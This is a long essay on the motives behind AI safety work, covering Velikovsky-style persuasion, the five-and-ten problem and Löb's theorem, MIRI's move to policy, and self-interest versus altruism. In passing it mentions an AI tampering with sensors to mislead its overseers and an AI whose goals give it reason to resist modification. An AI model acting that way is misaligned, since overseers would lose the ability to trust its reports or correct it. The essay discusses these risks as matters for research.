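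As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who reinterpreted ancient history to fit supposed catastrophes in the heavens, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, and the same happened through several rounds of replies. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Their books were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky's, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a shift in the Earth's orbit, so some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

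He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and says it is correct by Bayes' theorem. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, a convincing argument is no evidence that a claim is true. As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of the strange claims you hear are true, and that someone can make a convincing case for 90% of the true ones. Among 1,000 strange claims, 20 are true, and 18 of those come with a convincing case. The other 980 are false, and how strongly a convincing case supports a claim depends on how many of those 980 also come with one.

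| How often false claims come with a case that convinces you | False claims that convince you | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 882 | 18 / 900 = 2% |
| 30% | 294 | 18 / 312 ≈ 6% |
| 5% | 49 | 18 / 67 ≈ 27% |

In all three rows you have heard an argument and found it convincing. In the first row you have learned nothing, which was Alexander's situation with Velikovsky. In the last row the claim has become more than thirteen times as likely. The difference comes from how well you can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, so taking arguments seriously is only as good a policy as that ability. Muehlhauser's week of looking for counterarguments was useful only if he would probably have found a fatal flaw if there was one.

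The table does not cover how to act on a probability of 6% or 27%. A 6% chance that a strange claim about a catastrophe is true might justify spending a month reading about it, but quitting a job on the same evidence would be harder to defend. Much of the danger in taking arguments seriously comes from acting as if an argument were certain just because one can't refute it.

Alexander thinks that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, or at least the last skill anyone should learn. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he meets notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn the helplessness. They are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

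His remedy of deferring to the professors assumes that professors have studied the question, as archaeologists had studied the Bronze Age. A LessWrong reader looking for an expert verdict on the intelligence explosion in 2010 would have found few academics who had examined it at any length. Computer scientists were generally sceptical, but that was not the same as a considered rebuttal. By 2023 Carlsmith could cite experts who had signed public warnings or quit their jobs over AI, so anyone who has entered the field since then could have done so by deferring to experts. The ideal of taking arguments seriously therefore better explains why a few people arrived early than why many work on the problem now.

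### Reason without its usual safeguards

Phil Goetz's *Reason as Memetic Immune Disorder* (2009) argues that learning to reason can lead people to act on dangerous ideas they already hold. Goetz grew up hearing missionaries' stories about new converts who read the Bible and tried to do what it said, including following the Old Testament commandments. People raised as Christians laughed at this, because they had learned which commandments everyone ignores. In Goetz's metaphor, a culture becomes immune to its own dangerous ideas by developing blind spots that stop people from acting on them. These blind spots are illogical, so a person who learns to reason may remove them but keep the dangerous idea, and end up worse off than someone who never learned to reason.

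Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He cites a finding that over half of a group of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended Western colleges, and proposes that they learned there to draw logical conclusions from the Koran. Alexander makes a similar suggestion about engineers. But terrorist groups may prefer educated recruits, or students abroad may be lonely and angry. A commenter points out that converts choose their religion, so they are likely to be more zealous than people born into it even if immunity plays no part.

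The logical part of his argument is stronger. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates it as the claim that if you believe P and come to see that P implies Q, you are compelled to believe Q, which is dangerous if P is a bad idea you picked up somewhere. But this version omits another option, which is to reject Q and give up P. When Muehlhauser discovered that his worldview implied an intelligence explosion, he could have treated this as a reason to doubt his worldview. Taking the implication seriously requires a person to either accept Q or give up P, but it does not settle which.

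Goetz suggests listening to your feelings, since a repulsive conclusion may mean that you have lost your immunity to something. This only seems to conflict with Carlsmith's advice, because the two are concerned with different feelings. Carlsmith had no gut reaction because he could not picture the future, while Goetz has in mind the strong revulsion most people would feel at an argument for stoning adulterers. It is reasonable to give more weight to horror at something you are about to do than to a failure to imagine something that may happen to you.

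Anna Salamon of CFAR offered a more hopeful answer in *Making Your Explicit Reasoning Trustworthy*. She agreed that people avoid thinking about some subjects for fear of ending up with false beliefs, but thought this was because they lacked skills they could learn. One is checking the track record of each way of reaching conclusions, including your own theorising, expert opinion and gut feeling. She compared unreliable reasoning to a friend who is often wrong, but whom you can listen to safely once you know how they go wrong. This would move a person down the rows of the table, but only in fields with a track record to check, and nobody has one for the arrival of machines more capable than people.

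### From belief to action

Suppose that someone has sifted the arguments well and concluded that the danger is real. The reasoning that takes this person into AI safety work has three premises:

1. The evidence supports a serious risk from AI.
2. My conduct should fit my beliefs.
3. I care about what the risk threatens.

So I have reason to do something about it. (Strictly, the person must also believe that something they could do would help. That is another question of evidence, so it can go with the first premise.)

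Taking arguments seriously covers the first two premises. A person with this ideal will accept that the risk is real if the evidence supports it, however odd it sounds, and will let that belief affect their decisions. But the ideal does not include the third premise, and without it the same beliefs can lead to very different choices. An investor who becomes convinced that AI will soon surpass people may buy shares in chip makers, while someone else may stop saving for retirement and go travelling. Both have changed their lives because of the argument without doing anything for AI safety.

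Soares held the third premise before the others. He had wanted to save the world since his early teens, years before he knew that anyone thought AI might end it, and the argument only changed his idea of how to do it. When he joined MIRI, he wrote in a post quoted by the podcast London Futurists that he was turning his skills to "saving the universe". Without that wish, he might have read the Sequences, agreed with them entirely and stayed at Google.

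A commenter on Goetz's essay suggests that the ideal extends further. Many people say that every life matters equally, and enjoy films in which a small band of heroes saves the world. According to the commenter, the founders of the Singularity Institute were unusual because they took these common ideas seriously and acted on them. (Another reader disagreed, saying that plenty of young people hope to save the world, and that the institute's method was what seemed weird.) On the first commenter's view, most people already profess the third premise, and integrity, in the sense of living by what one says, is enough to make them act on it.

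Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* strengthens this reply. It describes a view on which sincerely affirming a statement is not enough to fully believe it. On this view, a father who says his children's happiness matters far more than their grades, but who looks pleased only when they get good grades, does not quite believe what he says. The same would be true of someone who calls AI the greatest danger facing humanity but never thinks about it again. If they want to mean what they say, they have a reason to change.

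But integrity can only make a person's conduct fit the beliefs they already have. A chess player who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime can't, with integrity, tell her friends that everything will be fine. If she also believes that she ought to help prevent the disaster, she fails by her own standards when she spends every day on chess. Otherwise, she can go on playing without inconsistency. And when someone's conduct conflicts with their professed values, they can resolve the conflict by changing either one. A person who says that all lives matter equally may start working to help strangers, or may admit that they never quite meant it.

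Integrity can take the place of feeling. Carlsmith worked on AI risk while much of him still expected life to go on as normal, and he met others who did the same. A person may judge that humanity's survival matters enormously but feel almost nothing when they think about it, and a dislike of hypocrisy may motivate them to do the work. They still have to value what is at stake, whether that is humanity, their own children or their own life.

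## Alignment as an intellectual challenge

A person who cares little about humanity's survival might still work on alignment purely out of interest, if the problem is as absorbing as number theory. Mathematicians spend years on questions with no practical use, and rationalists admire people who take on hard problems.

Agent foundations is the part of alignment that most resembles pure mathematics. Its researchers ask how something can reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the question with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. He can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model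 of it. Since she is made of the same material as everything else, she can alter herself or come across a copy of herself.

A good theory of Alexei exists. AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it defines the ideal choice for an agent that, like Alexei, is outside its world. Nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, show why with a choice that a small child could make.

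### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten. Now suppose that the agent is a program that knows its own code and the rules of the game, and that it chooses by proving theorems. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the following form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

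"If I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y."

If the agent finds a proof of such a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent has long enough to search, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because the game pays out whichever bill the agent takes, so you would not expect there to be a proof that the $5 is better.

The explanation needs two pieces of logic. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if the moon is made of cheese, I am the king of France" is a true statement. The other piece is Löb's theorem, from 1955. It says that if you can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", you can prove P itself. In symbols, with □X meaning "X is provable":

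□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that a reasoner can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the quoted sentence sounds like something a careful reasoner could say about any statement.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
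2. The agent searches long enough to find it. According to P, the $5 pays more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The game pays the agent $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. "If I take the $10, I get $0" therefore starts from something false, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code and the rules.
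6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove P outright. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring it nothing, and this counts as true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The mistake is in the agent's design rather than in the proof, because the design uses the logician's "if" to compare the options. Someone choosing between two bills wants to know what *would* happen if they took the other one, and the logician's "if" doesn't provide that information. Thinking for longer makes the problem worse, since the agent has more time to find the proof.

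The same argument does not prove that the $10 is better because the agent's code takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. If the two bills were swapped in the code, the agent would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is a slight cheat, so they also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whichever comparison it proves. That agent takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if the game's rules are rewritten in an equivalent form that is harder to work through, the proof of the face values gets longer while the spurious proof stays short, and the agent goes wrong again.

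### Repairs that fail

Perhaps the agent should use probabilities instead of proofs. The usual way to judge an action A is to ask how probable a good result B is given that action:

P(B|A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the agent already knows that it will not take the $10, then P(A) is 0 and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

A natural fix is to leave the agent slightly unsure what it will do, since no machine can be certain that its hardware works. The formula then gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly because it expects its circuits to be damaged in that case. It may always go left for this reason, without having learned anything about where the paths lead.

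Another repair makes the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. This works for the two bills, but it can still mislead an agent whose actions others can predict. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer cannot foresee a single random theft, so that theft may be profitable. But if the agent steals as a matter of policy, the interviewer will notice and not hire it. What the agent learns from its random thefts is therefore wrong for its ordinary behaviour.

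Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between $5 and $10 to show that nobody can yet say exactly what it means to weigh up actions you will not take, even when you know everything about the situation and only have to choose the larger sum. They are not predicting that a future machine will take the $5. The problem looks easy from outside because we can swap one agent for another and see which does better. But to do this we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and an agent inside the world doesn't start with that division. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may make the absurd prediction that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10, so people are evidently doing something that the theory leaves out.

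People who like puzzles enjoy this one because it takes a minute to state and has an obvious right answer, yet each repair fails for a different reason. The same theorem can also have better results. Suppose that two programs play a game in which each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. By a version of Löb's theorem, they both cooperate. This is surprising because each program's choice depends on the other's, so you would expect both to find no proof and refuse.

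### Curiosity as a method

MIRI published an earlier version of *Embedded Agency* as a series of illustrated posts in 2018. The last post, *Embedded Curiosities*, asks why anyone should work on the problems the series describes. Researchers had generally justified this work by the risk from AI, but the series had presented the problems as an intellectual puzzle "and not as an instrumental strategy". The post explains that people who see a puzzle only as a means to safety expect a direct connection between each problem and some future disaster, and there usually isn't one. For example, the author does not expect anyone to write an AI in second-order logic, or a real system to fail by being "too Bayesian".

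The connection with safety is looser. Today's basic concepts of agency fit Alexei but not Emmy. Developers who build very powerful systems with only those concepts will not properly understand what they are building. The author also doubts that developers will work out better concepts just by making systems more capable, because they can succeed without them, just as evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, without any understanding.

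Intellectual curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" MIRI chose these problems, but the post recommends it because it leads to better research. Someone who needs a result is tempted to rely on a doubtful premise to make progress, while a curious person returns to whatever still seems confusing and may find that an assumption everyone shared was wrong. The five-and-ten problem is an example, since most people would never think to question how an agent compares two sums of money. Anna Salamon's slogan for CFAR also recommended rationality for its own sake, in the hope that this would help the cause.

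This is MIRI's explanation of its research programme, and individuals may have had other reasons. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, describes him writing out a problem about famine and human extinction on a whiteboard "with visible pleasure". His colleague Anders Sandberg recalled spending days with him reducing one such problem to a box and three arrows. Toby Ord said that Bostrom would drop into his office at the end of the day, pose a question and leave him thinking about it all night. These people clearly enjoyed the work, but they could also have cared about its purpose, as surgeons can enjoy operating and care about their patients. Evidence that interest was the basic motive would have to come from someone who kept working on a problem after they stopped believing it mattered, or who did the work while expecting it to cause harm.

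### The "technically sweet" objection

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he was working on something he expected to cause harm. A New Yorker reporter heard him tell Bostrom, at a Royal Society meeting in London, that he did not expect AI to arrive before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too *sweet*".

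He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. At his security clearance hearing on 13 April 1954, Oppenheimer said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after they have succeeded in making it.

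Hinton's reply is unusually good evidence of motive, because it went against his own interest and he had a more respectable answer ready. But he was making AI more capable. Curiosity about how minds work doesn't favour alignment over capabilities, and building a mind is a very direct way to satisfy it. At the same meeting Demis Hassabis, the chief founder of DeepMind, said his company planned first to "solve intelligence" and then to use it to solve everything else. Someone who loved the five-and-ten problem might have been just as happy working for him. Curiosity also gives researchers little reason to stop. People worried about misaligned AI most want to avoid Oppenheimer's order of events, success first and argument afterwards, because they fear it will then be too late to argue.

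In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the alignment problem for the first time and decided that he had been completely wrong, and the organisation changed direction around 2003. Intelligent machines must have interested him as much before the change as after it, but his belief about what they would do to people had changed.

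Someone might reply that alignment contains questions that ordinary AI research doesn't address. *Embedded Agency* asks how an agent could trust a successor much more intelligent than itself, and how to build a system that helps people modify it when its goals give it a reason to resist. These are deep questions, and a curious person could easily find them more interesting than making a system faster, which would explain why some choose alignment. But their choice is then a matter of taste, and taste alone would give them no reason to refuse a more beautiful problem in capabilities research.

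Hinton's later conduct suggests that the appeal of discovery can fade. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and by then he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the New York Times he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. People look for an excuse when they judge their work by its consequences rather than its intellectual appeal.

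### Looking where the light is

Even within alignment, interest may lead people to the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a taste for theory, compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth believes that most people in the field work on problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He takes this as given, linking to arguments he and Nate Soares had made elsewhere, and asks how it happened.

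Much of his answer is about selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors may mislead the people watching. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on "debate", in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He soon has small, tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but it is very hard to tell whether his work matters. Once enough people like Alice have left, most of those still in the field are like Bob.

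Wentworth also describes Carol, who takes up the same problem as Alice. She notices that if an AI has tampered with the sensors, no feedback will reveal the failure. She wonders for a moment whether she could do without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then finds a justification, perhaps that partial progress is useful or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks refuting the justification does no good, since she will find another. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because they tend to see how to approach problems that leave others stuck. He blames recruitment through student effective altruism groups for the shortage of such people.

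The post warns about the pleasure of solving things, which is related to curiosity but rewards people for choosing problems they can solve. Bob stays because he feels that he is making progress and has money to continue. Carol's trouble might even be too little curiosity, because Yudkowsky's curious person will take a hard question with poor odds if it is more fun.

Researchers driven by curiosity are prone to keep working on a beautiful problem even if it doesn't matter. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier post on the EA Forum, criticises Paul Christiano, who helped to devise Alice's problem, in a similar way. It describes his research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", although nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment. This criticism seems to apply even more to the five-and-ten problem, since nobody trains today's AI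 systems to choose their actions by searching for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant answer with a comparison. A programmer complains that a theorist's model would take far too long to run, and the theorist explains that it isn't meant to be run, but to help people understand something that also occurs in programs they can run. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but it doesn't show that this particular theory will apply to the systems companies build.

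Two readers who reviewed Wentworth's post about a year later disagreed over how to choose problems. One thought much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. This reviewer read most of the post as a fan of physics-style research complaining that other people have different tastes. The other reviewer found the post insightful, but thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve "the problem" at all. This second reviewer thought the field should aim at a deep scientific understanding of AI, and that an obsession with the one big problem gets in the way.

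The second reviewer's advice depends on the word "well-developed". In most sciences, researchers learn from results which puzzles are worth studying. Alignment researchers who work on systems more intelligent than people get few such results, so their taste may go uncorrected for years. *Embedded Curiosities* more modestly recommends curiosity "at times", alongside the question of practical impact. That seems the safer policy for anyone trying to prevent a disaster, though someone who only wants an interesting life doesn't need to ask about impact.

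### MIRI moves away from technical research

MIRI had to decide what to do with its puzzles when its leaders stopped believing that the puzzles would help in time. It had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication first, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained why in its January 2024 strategy update.

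He gave two reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they had thought possible. An article by Yudkowsky in Time was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a United States Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the new order of priorities and said that the organisation would still support some technical research.

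The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. In its announcement, MIRI praised the team's work and said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

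MIRI behaved much as Alice did. Its leaders saw that they were making too little progress on a hard problem, and turned to governance. If they had valued the problem for its own sake, they would not have given it up for lack of time, since number theorists do not stop work because a proof may take fifty years. The decision is better evidence than a statement of motives, because MIRI gave up the research it was best known for. It confirms what *Embedded Curiosities* said about the ultimate reason.

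MIRI's move away from research reveals less about the researchers themselves. An organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe could hardly keep paying for work on puzzles that its leaders thought would not help, however much its staff loved them. Some people who disagreed with the move also appealed to the mission. In a footnote to the strategy update, one person at MIRI wrote that research was still the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it directed at safety standards. In a comment on the June announcement, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time for research would let go of the people who could use it. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that they personally thought it was good that the work existed.

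Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost his job, carried on with the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reported that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding. For the sake of his "sanity & happiness", he was mostly taking a break from worrying about money and getting back to "the most important things". His motives are hard to separate, because he expected the work to make him happier, as someone drawn by interest would, but also called it important. He may have had more hope in the research than Soares and Yudkowsky did.

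### Agent foundations since 2024

In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote in a comment on a forum post by Roko that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's agent foundations work, which had ten full-time staff, as closed in 2024. It estimates that about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and the MIRI team would have made up less than 2% of that total. Newcomers who want an interesting problem now have many others to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises some 800 links to work across the field.

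The former MIRI researchers set out to continue their work independently. One supporter at first thought the split was a serious mistake, but later came to believe that the researchers would do better with their own base than in an organisation that had lost faith in their work. The supporter was trying to find them a legal sponsor, probably an umbrella body for individual researchers, since they had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Theorists could also meet at ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth singled out for praise.

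MIRI's departure may have harmed the reputation of agent foundations. A commenter under Wentworth's post argued that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations, but that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. The reviewer who defended choosing tractable problems was more optimistic, writing that alignment was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches", but gave no figures. By that account, agent foundations has continued without the institution that made it known, and its researchers now have to persuade other funders that their puzzles matter.

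## How these motives differ from altruism

Arguments about motives often conflate altruism, effective altruism as an outlook, and membership of the effective altruism movement. A researcher who spends years on agent foundations may care about humanity, the puzzles, or both, and may never have been to an effective altruism meeting.

Altruism is caring about others for their own sake, enough to do something for them. An altruist may care about some people more than others. A man who gives up his weekends to coach the children on his street is an altruist, even if he has never asked whether children elsewhere need him more.

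A football coach who wanted to be an effective altruist could not commit to a cause in advance. He would have to count distant children equally with his neighbours' and look for whatever would help them most, which might have nothing to do with football.

Membership in effective altruism (EA) means going to the conferences, posting on the forum and calling oneself an EA. Many people share the outlook without doing these things. Dahlgren, in *On my relation to effective altruism*, recalls thinking of herself as "EA adjacent" ever since reading Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* at school, long before she went on any retreats. *Elements of EA* recommends a bespoke identity to people who, like its author, strongly believe in some parts of the movement but feel sceptical of others or excluded from them.

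Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute eleven years before effective altruism had a name, so the movement cannot have brought him to AI. The aim he gave in 2011, that life of human origin should survive and thrive, is altruistic by any ordinary standard. Whether he has the effective altruist's outlook is less clear. He multiplies lives by probabilities and counts strangers' lives in full, but he settled on AI in 2000 and has stayed with it. He would presumably say that nothing more important has come up, but an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the reason or whether he is attached to the cause.

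A rationalist who dislikes the EA movement, or who has never compared AI with malaria as a cause, may still do safety work for altruistic reasons.

### What would make each person stop

People with different motives can do the same daily work, but they should differ in what would make them give it up. The table shows what someone with only one motive should do in each of four cases: the risk from AI turns out to be tiny, another cause turns out to do more good per hour, alignment becomes dull because only routine testing is left, or the danger turns out to threaten only the researcher's own family.

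| Motive | The risk is tiny | Another cause does more good | Alignment is dull | Only their family is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Leaves | Leaves | Stays | Leaves, if others need help more |
| Altruism without comparing causes | Leaves | Probably stays | Stays | Stays |
| Survival of self and family | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Intellectual challenge | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
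| Wanting to know whether AI is dangerous | Leaves once sure | Stays | Stays until sure | Stays until sure |

The last column looks harsh on effective altruists. Nearly all of them would drop everything to save their own children, but they would do it out of love, and few would claim it was the most good they could do.

Taking arguments seriously has no row in the table because it has no stopping point of its own. It makes people act on whichever motive they have. An effective altruist who didn't take arguments seriously could agree that another cause is better and still keep working on their current one for ten years.

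Most people have several motives, so the tests are less informative than they look. If someone stays after alignment work becomes dull, that shows only that they had some reason besides interest. Leaving is more informative, because it shows that none of their other reasons was strong enough to keep them.

The effective altruism movement has been through something like the second test, except that its members moved towards AI. The movement grew up largely around global poverty, and many members switched to AI when they became convinced that they could do more good there. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, made AI its main focus. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, reports that a plurality of the movement's efforts now go towards preventing extinction by AI, and that its university-aged members work almost exclusively on that. The older members who switched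 did what the table predicts. The students' motives are harder to infer. If they joined after the movement had settled on AI, some may never have compared causes, and it is unclear whether they would leave AI if a comparison favoured another cause.

### Self-preservation

Even a selfish person with no concern for the distant future has something to lose if AI kills everyone. The best-known version of this appeal to self-interest is Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Effective altruists were then arguing for AI safety on the basis of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Alexander thought this was a strange way to introduce a danger that might arrive within decades. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If you are under about fifty, he wrote,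 unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know".

The slogan is about you and your friends, but Alexander's argument still relies on concern for strangers, even though it doesn't require caring about people who don't exist yet. He reckons that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the most cost-effective charities. He also compares lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain with a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each is worth 100 million lives, and only someone who also counts future generations has a reason to prefer preventing the war. He thinks cases where this makes a difference almost never arise in practice.

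Without that care, the argument for a career in AI safety becomes much weaker. Suppose that a career reduces the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in ten million. An impartial altruist multiplies the two:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives

This is one life for every hundred hours of an 80,000-hour working life, or 800 lives in total. At Alexander's figure of roughly $4,300 a life, doing as much good through donations would take about $3.4 million. An effective altruist who could earn and give away more than that has a reason to do so instead.

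A person who cares only about their own survival gains one ten-millionth of a life, or about two minutes if they have forty years left. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death should pay one dollar for this gain. If they care about a partner and three children as much as themselves, they should pay five dollars.

The danger to them may still be large. A 10% chance of dying soon shortens the life expectancy of someone with forty years left by about four years, which is a good reason to worry, to read about the subject and to vote for politicians who take it seriously. But they get nearly all the benefit of other people's safety work whether or not they join in. Even someone who reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be an extraordinary achievement, would add only about two weeks to their own life expectancy.

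A rationalist interested in decision theory might object that people who think alike will choose alike, so each should choose as if for the whole group. But even if one person's choice settled what all of the roughly 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 would do, and each had the effect above, each would still gain less than a day of life. With a million such people, far more than the field has, the combined effect would be ten percentage points, or four years of life each, and self-interest would begin to look like a serious reason.

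In 2022 a safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist put the chance that a 23-year-old man in Britain would die because of AI within thirty years at 3.7%, against 5.3% for natural causes. The researcher did not think this justified the work on purely selfish grounds because, as with climate change, one person's effort makes little difference to that person. They later explained that they worked on AI safety "for consequentialist reasons" but found the danger to themselves more motivating. This seems a sensible use of self-preservation because, as Carlsmith found, people can be convinced of the risk and still not feel it, and imagining their own death may help when a figure of 8 billion doesn't.

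A selfish person might still take an AI safety job for the pay, the interesting problems or the colleagues. But these would then be their main reasons, and a company that builds AI may offer more of all three.

Self-preservation can even be a reason to build the dangerous machine sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He assumes that without superintelligence they have forty years left on average, and that with it medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when:

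(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If successful AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. These figures come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often better, but usually only for a few years. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where the patient will die without an operation but may be better off waiting for a better surgeon.

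Bostrom counts everyone alive, so he isn't recommending selfishness, and he leaves future generations for later work. But a selfish person can do the same calculation for themselves. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying in the next year, and launching AI now carries a 10% risk. Ignoring the value of the extra ordinary year, a year's delay is better for them only if it brings the risk below about 9.1%, because 0.99 × 0.909 is about 0.90. For someone older, with a 6% chance of dying that year, the risk would need to fall below about 4%. An altruist who counts all future generations might wait for a far smaller improvement.

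*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Its author worries that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. If a selfish company is waiting for acceptable odds, a partial improvement in safety could lead it to launch.

Some people who fear for their lives don't want to hurry AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes at 58 about his prospects of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse, and finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. Someone who fears death still has to decide whether to be more afraid of AI or of old age.

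William MacAskill raised the same problem in a comment under Alexander's post. People who come to AI safety to save themselves may learn how much aligned AI could do for them, decide the risk is worth it and become accelerationists. If AI progress slows, they may "just do whatever", while people who care about the long-term future look for the next best way to help it. He recommended promoting goals rather than means. If you tell people to eat less meat for their health, they may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help if your goal was to spare animals.

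Another commenter replied that very few people accept the argument about AI and then decide to work on something else because they don't care about future generations. That may well be true, but MacAskill was asking what people would do if the danger receded, which nobody has been able to observe yet. A further commenter pointed out that longtermists want the risk to be permanently low, whereas someone motivated only by self-preservation wants it to be low until they die.

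### Doing good first or truth first

Some people think effective altruists and rationalists rank the same values differently. A commenter on Julia Wise's *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* (2025) writes that effective altruists put doing good first and value truth-seeking because it helps, while rationalists put truth-seeking first and doing good "(or Doing Things)" somewhat lower. The commenter says this makes some effective altruist organisations more likely to persist with projects that look good but are harmful in a way rationalists would have noticed sooner.

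When asked for an example, the commenter named Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research. The commenter thought the funder was relying on future AI systems to help solve alignment, but was paying too little for the theory needed to ask those systems the right question. The commenter also thought the grants might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. The commenter had met two people who had partly burned out because the available jobs involved work they thought would not matter.

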